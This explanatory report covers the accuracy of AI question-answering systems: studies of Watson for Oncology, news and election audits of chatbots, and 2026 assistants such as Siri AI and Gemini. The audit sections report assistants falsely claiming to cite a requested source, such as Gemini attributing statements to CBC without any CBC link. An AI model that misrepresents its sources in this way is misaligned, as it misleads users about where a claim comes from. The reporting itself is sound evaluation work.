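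Simpler programs often agreed with doctors more than Watson did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of decision trees, which are essentially flowcharts of clinical guidelines. Seven reported agreement of 81% or more, and one program reached 99% on 1,873 German prostate cancer patients. These results suggest that a program agrees with doctors mainly when it contains the rules they already follow. They don't prove that flowcharts give better advice, because the patients differed from Watson's.

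Hospitals could adapt Watson in the same way. Bumrungrad's doctors follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and the hospital added local treatments to the system. Its Watson program manager told STAT that the doctors saw little point in hearing back what they had just taught it. Such changes raise concordance without giving experienced doctors any new information.

#### Survival and agreement

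A few studies measured patient survival. In a Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Two studies of colorectal cancer also found better survival when treatment matched Watson's advice.

These results do not establish that Watson was right, because the two groups of patients were not alike. Wu and colleagues point out that patients with advanced disease, other illnesses or poor general health were more likely to receive a treatment that Watson had not recommended. Many of them would have died sooner whatever the treatment. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without Watson could have settled the question, but none of the 26 studies did this.

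### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* (Simon, DiNardo and colleagues, 2019) describes three functions: summarising a patient's history, suggesting approved treatments or clinical trials, and advising on the patient's care. The hospital spent more than three years and over $60 million on the system, much of that money on outside consultants, then shelved it without putting it into clinical use.

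The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that a University of Texas audit found MD Anderson had skirted purchasing rules while spending $62.1 million. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, the auditors did not assess how well the system worked, so the project's collapse is not a measure of its accuracy. The same article quotes IBM calling the pilot "a success".

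Lynda Chin, who led the project and left MD Anderson before it ended, told STAT about three obstacles. The first was reading medical records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and vary from doctor to doctor. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Chin said. The second was working out how to test the safety of such a tool, satisfy regulators and fit it into doctors' daily work. The third was a lack of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show reliably which small groups respond to which treatment, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

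Chin had an interest in blaming the technology, because the audit had criticised purchasing under Chin's leadership. But other people described the same difficulty with records. In 2015 a Cleveland Clinic doctor who was working on a Watson tool to summarise patient records told IEEE Spectrum, "We are not there yet." *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that AI systems of the time could not understand ambiguity in medical documents or notice the subtle clues a doctor would. MD Anderson also changed its record system during the project. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to match, so it could not use current patient data.

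These obstacles help explain why adapting a question answering system to a specialised field can be much harder than adapting it from one set of general questions to another. IBM adapted Watson from *Jeopardy!* to TREC questions in a few weeks, but those questions were short, complete sentences with known answers. In a cancer hospital, someone has to assemble the question from a messy record, and experts may not agree on the answer. A system could be excellent at finding facts in text and still fail to handle either problem, so the failure in Houston is no reason to doubt IBM's figures for *Jeopardy!*

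### IBM's replies and the end of Watson Health

IBM told STAT that Chin's project was separate from Watson for Oncology, which Sloan Kettering's specialists had validated before hospitals used it. IBM said Watson for Oncology could extract a good deal of text from patient records, though a clinician had to verify the result. It added that hospitals could customise the product and that international advisers were reviewing its performance.

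Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, answered the charge that the training favoured one American hospital's habits by saying that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data". That can't be right for a system whose recommendations came from a small group of doctors, and IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of the trainers, had a better defence. He called the preference "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. This is a fair argument for a hospital with no specialists, but weaker for Rigshospitalet, which had its own specialists.

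Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology, and asked whether anyone had ever run one for parachutes. Watson's benefit was less obvious than a parachute's, because for most patients it suggested what their doctors would have done anyway. Where it differed, nobody could tell without a trial whether patients would be better off following its advice.

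By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*, from Telehealth and Telecare Aware, recounts that IBM formed Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on health data companies, some of which then shrank. In 2021 the division had nearly $1 billion in annual revenue but no profit, and the Wall Street Journal reported that IBM was considering selling it, which IBM later did.

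Researchers still use concordance to test newer systems. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies that compared language models with hospital cancer teams, and all but one had 100 patients or fewer. Agreement was 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer cases and 93% in a study of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 171 prostate cancer cases. All these models are now several generations old.

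## Journalists' and fact-checkers' audits of answers about current affairs

News organisations and fact-checkers test assistants on elections, wars and other recent events, where a correct answer can quickly become wrong. Most of their audits cover language-model assistants that can search the web, such as Gemini and ChatGPT, and people usually grade the answers. Published failure rates range from about 6% to 90%, mainly because auditors counted different things as failures.

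### The broadcasters' study of 2025

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, according to the EBU. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The organisers chose these from questions audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Broadcasters could add questions about local news, but the main figures come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

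The journalists graded each answer on five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- Sourcing, or whether the cited sources supported the claims
- Separation of opinion from fact
- Editorialization, or whether the assistant added opinions that were not in the source
- Context, or whether a non-expert would get a complete answer that did not mislead

For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". Popular Information reports that they graded anonymised answers.

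| Answers with a significant issue | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 20% |

Gemini did far worse than the others overall, almost entirely because of its sourcing. The four assistants were within four points of each other on accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance with about 675 answers each. In 2025, people therefore had good reason to avoid Gemini if they wanted links to check, but little reason to prefer any of the four if they only wanted correct facts.

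The broadcasters had an interest in the result. In the foreword, the BBC and the EBU warn that AI answers may be drawing readers away from news sites, and ask for more control over how AI companies use their content. One participant, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. Anonymised answers make it harder for graders to favour one product, but don't prevent them from being strict with every product.

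### Significant issues and wrong answers

An answer counted toward the 45% if it had a significant issue on any one criterion. Only 20% of answers had a significant accuracy issue, so 25% had significant issues only on other criteria. For Gemini, that share was at least 54% (76% minus at most 22%). For example, Gemini answered the question about Türkiye for the Dutch broadcaster NOS without a source, with a note that the country's status was too widely known to need one.

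The 20% figure omits some errors because it excludes answers whose accuracy had only "some issues". When lesser faults are included, 81% of answers had at least one issue of any kind.

A study by the company Forum AI found an even larger gap between the share of answers with any fault and the share with factual errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

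The measured fault rate also depends on whether an audit counts individual claims or whole answers. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They found that the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine (11%), according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). If such faults occurred independently, an overview with six claims would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one (1 − (8/9)⁶). Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated; the rest lacked a citation but were not necessarily false.

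### Missing and misleading sources

In the EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Graders found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. The graders found the statements in CBC's reporting only in interviews with experts.

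The wording of the questions may have encouraged these false attributions. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to use the requested source without doing so. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so they may have seen fewer false attributions than the study found.

Assistants may sometimes fail to cite broadcasters because the broadcasters restrict access to their websites. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) points out that the BBC tells AI companies' programs to stay off its website and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. An assistant that follows this instruction can't easily cite the BBC, even if it searches well.

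Other assistants listed irrelevant sources, and a long list makes an answer look carefully researched to anyone who doesn't open the links. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico's new American name, but used only three of them. The other six included one on first-class train seats and one on a 2012 mumps outbreak.

Assistants could also cite sources that were real and relevant but unsuitable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting, and altered the quote. Across all four assistants, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes had a significant problem with those quotes, compared with 20% for Gemini alone.

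Poor sourcing makes answers less accurate as well as harder to check. The Stanford researchers classified 1,497 wrong answers about the news and found that in 39% the assistant had failed to find a relevant page. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. When it found the right page, it nearly always answered correctly, so search limited its accuracy, as it had Watson's on *Jeopardy!*

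### Outdated answers

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot each named Francis in at least one answer. One Copilot answer named Francis and also gave the date of his death. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

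Language models are prone to giving outdated answers because much of what they learned in training was true only when it was written. A web search helps only if the assistant identifies which page is newer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

Assistants had the most trouble with stories whose figures were changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The average across the 30 news questions therefore depends heavily on which ones the broadcasters chose. People who mainly ask about settled facts would see a far lower error rate.

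Some outdated answers were hard for users to recognise. Two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space for nine months, but when Yle asked Gemini why, it answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. A user who only half remembered the story might well have believed the answer.

### Changes between 2024 and 2026

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists graded the same four assistants on 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, the share was 37%.

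The first test covered 362 answers and the second 237, so the 14-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the share with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. Gemini improved the most on accuracy, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Gemini's sourcing hardly changed, with significant issues in about 47% of answers.

The questions changed with the news between the two tests, which could have made the second set easier or harder. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free versions in 2025. If the free versions were weaker, the real improvement was larger than the figures show.

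Assistants also became more willing to answer. Gemini refused 12 of the BBC's questions in the first test and none in the second, and across all the broadcasters the four assistants refused only 0.5% of questions. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to figures the EBU quotes. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

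The error rate nearly doubled partly because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. In 2024 they attempted 69% of the questions and repeated a false claim on 18% of all questions, or 26% of those they attempted. The failure rate among attempts therefore rose from 26% to 35%. The share of questions that a chatbot answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%.

The EBU's page for the study lists no 2026 round. The Stanford audit tested newer models on a similar topic. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers generated 2,100 questions from each day's reporting by six BBC regional services and put them to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

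These scores look much better than the EBU's, but the questions were multiple choice, and each asked for a specific detail from a single BBC article, such as a figure or a location. When the researchers removed the answer options in a separate check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. A fall of that size would put Gemini 3 Flash at about 79%. That result isn't directly comparable with the EBU's finding that 20% of answers had a major accuracy issue, because the EBU's journalists judged everything in each answer.

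Accuracy also depended on the language. The chatbots averaged 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. They often answered Hindi questions using English pages that gave different figures. For example, the BBC had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry website.

The researchers then changed one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions so that each contained a false assumption. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of these errors but chose the right final answer only 55% of the time. People often misremember a name or a date, so this result may reflect ordinary use better than the 93.7%.

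### The same question every day

Most auditors ask each question once. An assistant that answers a question correctly six days out of seven will usually pass, even though thousands of people may get the wrong answer on the other day.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its benchmark to detect this. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a series, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own model answers and judged the chatbots' answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which covers balance and avoiding misinformation.

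Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the sensitive civic questions. The chatbots usually gave essentially the same answer when a question was repeated, but in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent. One model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Outdated information was a recurring problem here too. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current, which matters when people ask about their own rights or benefits. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, and users may not know that the rules differ.

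The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it shows which kinds of mistake occur better than it estimates how often. It also can't show whether two people who ask the same question on the same day get the same answer. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers are studying this for elections, but they told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

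### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Someone given the wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote, and the correct deadline is easy to confuse with another state's or last year's. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules differ across the 50 American states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that the details change with every election.

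The day before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR published the results of a study of how seven AI products answered real voters' questions (McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The products were Gemini, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the study for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good.

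NPR reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in data from October were outdated or inaccurate, including 5.9% of all answers in which the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy varied widely between products. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Three of those four are Google's, so its products probably did better than the 13.9% average, although this rough calculation doesn't separate their results from Perplexity's.

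States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026. It found that the assistants had improved, but that they sent users to their state's official election website, where a deadline is easy to check, less than half the time.

Earlier results on elections are a poor guide to the current products. In early 2024, four of five chatbots tested wrongly told users that Nevada would stop registering voters weeks before election day, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. That summer, Gemini often declined to answer questions about the British general election, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. By 2026 Gemini was answering questions about voting, though in a separate NPR test it still declined to suggest candidates. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and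 Meta AI suggested them after two or three prompts.

### False claims before and after a fact check

Two audits in 2026 asked chatbots about false stories then circulating and got very different results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russian shells hit a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

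In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. An answer succeeded if it corrected the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

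The strict rule excluded some partly useful answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this answer as a success, reasoning sensibly that many readers would have stopped before then.

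AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and corrected the false story most of the time, while the summaries in Microsoft's Bing usually did not. The test was too small to rank products with similar scores. A score of 75% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points, and pairing the questions probably makes it larger.

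NPR also compared the tools with ordinary search results, which most audits don't do. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story. Chatbots left the story unchallenged less often than search pages did, and AI summaries did so more often. The rule favoured search engines, because one good link was enough to pass even if the user would never have opened it. Chatbots did better despite this rule, so their advantage is convincing, but the rule makes the summaries' disadvantage less certain.

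No one knows how well people would have done. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic", but nobody gave the questions to students. The EBU's headline figures don't include news articles graded on the same five criteria. Newspapers also misquote people and leave out context, so a reader can't tell from the 45% how much worse the assistants were than newspapers.

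Full Fact's other audit was much less favourable. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were investigating and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, counting errors by several models about the same claim as one. At least one Gemini model made the error in 24 of the 39 cases. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

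Most of the errors involved pictures or videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all identified an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified a video of a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two audits. Full Fact first asked its questions before publishing its own corrections, whereas NewsGuard's narratives were up to seven months old and many had probably been debunked elsewhere. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, several models corrected their answers and cited its articles. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly the second time.

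NPR cites work by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack that fits this explanation. In that work, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. An assistant may therefore be good at finding corrections others have written but poor at judging a claim in the hours before a correction exists.

Six of the 39 errors that Full Fact found came after it had published a correction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro kept identifying a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quote attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

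Both audits tested assistants on claims that had already fooled people, where mistakes were likely, so their results don't estimate how often assistants give false answers to ordinary questions about the news.

### The companies' replies

Google objected to both audits. It told NPR that its products had performed well but that it disagreed with the method, because many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. It also said the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair when estimating everyday accuracy, but less relevant to people who have just seen a false story and want to know if it is true.

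Google told Full Fact that the charity had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel. Full Fact did use an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly, instead of the consumer product. Two of its three Gemini models were from the older 2.5 generation. However, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was involved in nine of the 39 errors, so old models can't explain all of them.

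Google added that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google entered them on the Gemini website. However, Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online. The check shows that Gemini could find a published correction, but not how it would have answered on the day the reporters first asked.

OpenAI also told Full Fact that testing through an API doesn't reproduce the usual experience of ChatGPT, and objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that couldn't open a link may never have received the picture, in which case the answer should have disclosed that. Describing the picture anyway was still an error, but a different one from misjudging an image the model had processed.

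Anthropic made a similar objection to the voting study, saying some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the part that used an API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

Several companies changed their products in response to the audits. Google said it had already updated some of its answers to NPR's questions. Microsoft told NPR that its AI services base their answers on search results, and after NPR sent it the failed searches, they stopped producing AI summaries. Better results on those searches would now be weak evidence of how the services would handle the next false story, just as Alexa's improvement on a question that Cognilytica kept repeating was weak evidence of how it would answer new ones.

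## Siri AI, Gemini and Alexa+ on hard questions in 2026

The health tests and news audits of 2025 and 2026 graded Gemini's answers but not those of Siri AI or Alexa+. Outsiders know about Siri AI's accuracy mainly from reviewers who tried it on their own phones between June and November 2026. Some of them compared it with Gemini, but none compared it with Alexa+. Their reviews show how the assistants fail but provide very little evidence of how often.

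### How Siri AI answers a question

Siri AI uses different sources for different questions. If someone asks when and where to see the next solar eclipse, it writes an answer from current information on the web, according to Apple. If someone asks for a hotel confirmation number, it searches an index of the user's emails, messages and photos, which stays on the device. It can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen.

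Siri AI uses several language models. Apple lists four, along with a fifth model that makes images.

| Model | Where it runs | Size or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's chips | General use |
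| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On servers with Nvidia's chips, in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a model with more of them can generally store more facts. Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in the slower storage that also holds photos and apps. For each request, the model loads only the parts it is likely to need.

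Bhutani explains that the phone handles simple requests itself and sends selected relevant information to the cloud for harder ones. Two people who ask Siri AI the same question may therefore get answers from different models. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* notes that the standard iPhone 17 and the iPhone 16 Pro Max can't run Core Advanced, and that devices without it have to use the cloud for many features, which takes longer. A cloud model may contain more knowledge than the one on the device, so the more expensive phone isn't necessarily more accurate.

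Apple built all these models with Google. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes them as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. Distillation trains one model to imitate the output of another, usually larger, model. The new model can come close to the original on some tasks and fall well short on others, so its accuracy has to be tested separately. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

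Siri AI was available only in English when it came out in September. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. It planned to add four more languages by the end of the year, including Turkish and Vietnamese (Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Adds Languages*). In late October, Siri AI was available in the European Union on Macs but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches.

### Gemini and Alexa+ as products

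Google uses the name "Gemini" for both a family of models and the assistant that uses them. The assistant can read a phone's screen, draw on the user's personal data and act inside Google's own apps. Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, found it much less useful with other companies' apps, partly because the available connections vary by country. In North America, it works with the grocery service Instacart and the property site Zillow. Singh, who lives in India, used only one of the outside apps on Gemini's list every day. Reviewers in different countries could therefore rate the same assistant very differently.

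Alexa+ uses more than one company's models, so a score for one of Anthropic's Claude models applies to it only if that model answers the question. Even then, Amazon's software controls what information the model gets and how long it has to reply.

### Apple's ratings of its own models

While Siri AI was still in testing, Apple published ratings by its own staff, who compared the new models' answers with those of the 2025 versions, and the new dictation system with the old one. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

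| Comparison | Preferred the new system | Preferred the old system | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, questions about images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

The larger text model improved much more than the smaller one. When the graders had a preference, they chose the new cloud model 88% of the time (64.7/73.4) and the new version of Core 66% of the time (45.6/68.9).

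These percentages do not show how many answers were right. A grader could prefer one model's answer for being clearer even if both models gave the correct date for an eclipse, or both gave the wrong one. Apple's graders assessed truthfulness, presentation and how well a model followed instructions, but Apple published no separate result for truthfulness, the only one of the three closely related to accuracy.

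Apple also reports that overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud's responses was about 36% higher than with the 2025 model's, and that satisfaction with Cloud Pro's was about 10% higher again. Cloud Pro's score was therefore about 50% higher than the 2025 model's (1.36 × 1.10 = 1.50). These are relative improvements, and Apple doesn't give the 2025 model's score, so Cloud Pro's absolute score is unknown. If satisfaction is the share of responses that graders found good enough, a rise from 40% to 60% would fit the published figures, and so would a rise from 60% to 90%.

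### What public tests of models measure

AI companies often report their models' scores on public sets of difficult questions. Apple gave none in its account of the new models, but promised benchmarks in a later technical report. Three well-known tests cover the main kinds of hard question.

SimpleQA Verified, from Google, consists of 1,000 short factual questions selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. A typical SimpleQA question asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The questions are hard because the facts are obscure, but they need little or no reasoning, so they mainly test what the model retained from training.

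BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, tests multi-step web search. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, is known for humour, received help from ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, which anyone can check in a few minutes, but finding it requires searching for candidates and discarding those that fail a condition. Stanford's restaurant questions also combined several conditions, but the system could look them all up in one database.

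Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields, such as how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Very few customers will ask Siri such questions, so the test measures the limits of a model's knowledge and reasoning more than its performance in everyday use.

SimpleQA Verified has an unusual scoring rule because a model may decline to answer. The score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of accuracy and precision. It simplifies to:

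score = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

Here *C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *A* the number of questions attempted. A model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right scores 80/150, or 53%. A model that attempts all 100 and gets 54 right scores 108/200, or 54%. The second model ranks higher even though it gave 46 wrong answers and the first gave 10. Many people would prefer the first model in an assistant that reads out a single answer.

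### Why an assistant can score differently from its model

The simplest reason is that the question may be answered by a different model from the one with the published score. As an invented example, suppose an assistant's small model handles 60 of 100 questions and gets 70% of them right, while its large model handles the other 40 and gets 95% right. The assistant gives 42 + 38 = 80 correct answers, but a customer who had read only about the large model would expect 95. Apple's account does not give the share of questions that each of its models receives.

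Search can raise or lower an assistant's score. If the underlying model can't supply the name of an award winner, the assistant may find it online, so it can score much higher than the model does without search. But it can also find the wrong page, as chatbots sometimes did in Stanford's news audit.

Assistants also have less time, because someone talking to a phone expects a reply in seconds, while a model can spend many minutes on a BrowseComp question. IBM gave Watson thousands of processors so it could answer quickly, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't easily do that for every question, so it may choose a faster model or a shorter search.

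Most tests with short answers also ignore anything else the assistant adds, so a reply can be marked right even if it includes a false claim. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

### Gemini and AI Overviews on the same questions

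Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can differ considerably from Gemini. The British consumer organisation Which? put the same questions to Gemini and to Google's search engine. In *Can you trust AI?*, Which? warns readers not to assume that the two work the same way just because both come from Google.

Which? could compare the two products directly only on questions that both answered. This fairly compares the quality of their answers but leaves out how often each product provides one. A missing overview matters less on a screen than a missing answer would on a speaker, because the user can still read the ordinary search results.

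Which? also found that, on one question, some of the AI tools pointed to dubious paid services when free ones were available. Users could have paid unnecessarily, but a test of facts could miss this kind of mistake because each service may have existed and done roughly what the tool described.

The strongest accuracy figures for AI Overviews are still those from the news audits, and they don't apply to Gemini or Siri AI.

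### Spoken and typed questions

No published study appears to have asked Siri AI, Gemini or Alexa+ the same questions in both speech and text, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lose when people speak instead of type. The loss could vary a good deal with the question. Mishearing "the" in a question about an eclipse probably won't change the answer, but mishearing the name of a drug, as the older assistants often did, may lead to an answer about something else.

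Apple's dictation ratings are the closest thing to evidence for Siri AI. Graders preferred the new system on all seven qualities, but while "meaning capture" is relevant, others such as punctuation, capital letters and layout hardly matter in a spoken question. The ratings also apply only to Core Advanced, so they don't measure dictation on the many phones that can run Siri AI but not that model.

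Reviewers have found problems with speech that a typed test would miss. The technology podcaster podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, found that an Apple Watch often ignored a spoken command unless the wearer held the button down for a full second after speaking. During a live show, podfeet read aloud a sarcastic "great job" to Siri from an old blog post. A nearby speaker recognized the words correctly but thanked podfeet for the compliment, which was neither sincere nor directed at the speaker.

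Podfeet also asked Siri AI for a way to dictate ideas, with pauses, into a note. It recommended Voice Control, an accessibility feature for operating a device by speech. Someone grading only the text of the answer would probably have passed it, because the suggestion was plausible and the instructions seem to have been clear, but the resulting note was almost entirely nonsense.

### Ten questions for Siri AI and Gemini

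In June, Grabham asked Siri AI and Gemini ten questions meant to test reasoning, memory, honesty and creativity. Three of them have no correct answer, since they ask for a poem about Wi-Fi, a view on whether lying is ever acceptable, and something the assistant doesn't know. A fourth is deliberately ambiguous. The user says they are flying from London to Sydney tomorrow and asks what the weather will be like. The best reply probably gives Sydney's forecast for the day after tomorrow, when the flight would normally land, but a grader could also accept London's weather tomorrow or a request to clarify.

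The other six questions have answers that a grader can check. Besides the question about two trains, they include three old puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, though many people say the ball costs 10 cents. Gemini correctly answered this puzzle and another in which a farmer has 17 sheep and "all but 9 die", which leaves nine.

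Both puzzles appear on many websites, so a model could have learned the answers without being able to work them out. Changing the numbers would make a better test. If the bat and ball cost $1.30 together and the bat costs 90 cents more than the ball, the ball costs 20 cents. A model that had only memorised the original answer would probably get this wrong.

Another question is who won the 2034 football World Cup. The correct reply is that it hasn't taken place, and the year makes the false assumption easy to notice. Gemini 3 Pro's results in Stanford's news audit suggest that false assumptions about a detail of a recent event are harder to spot.

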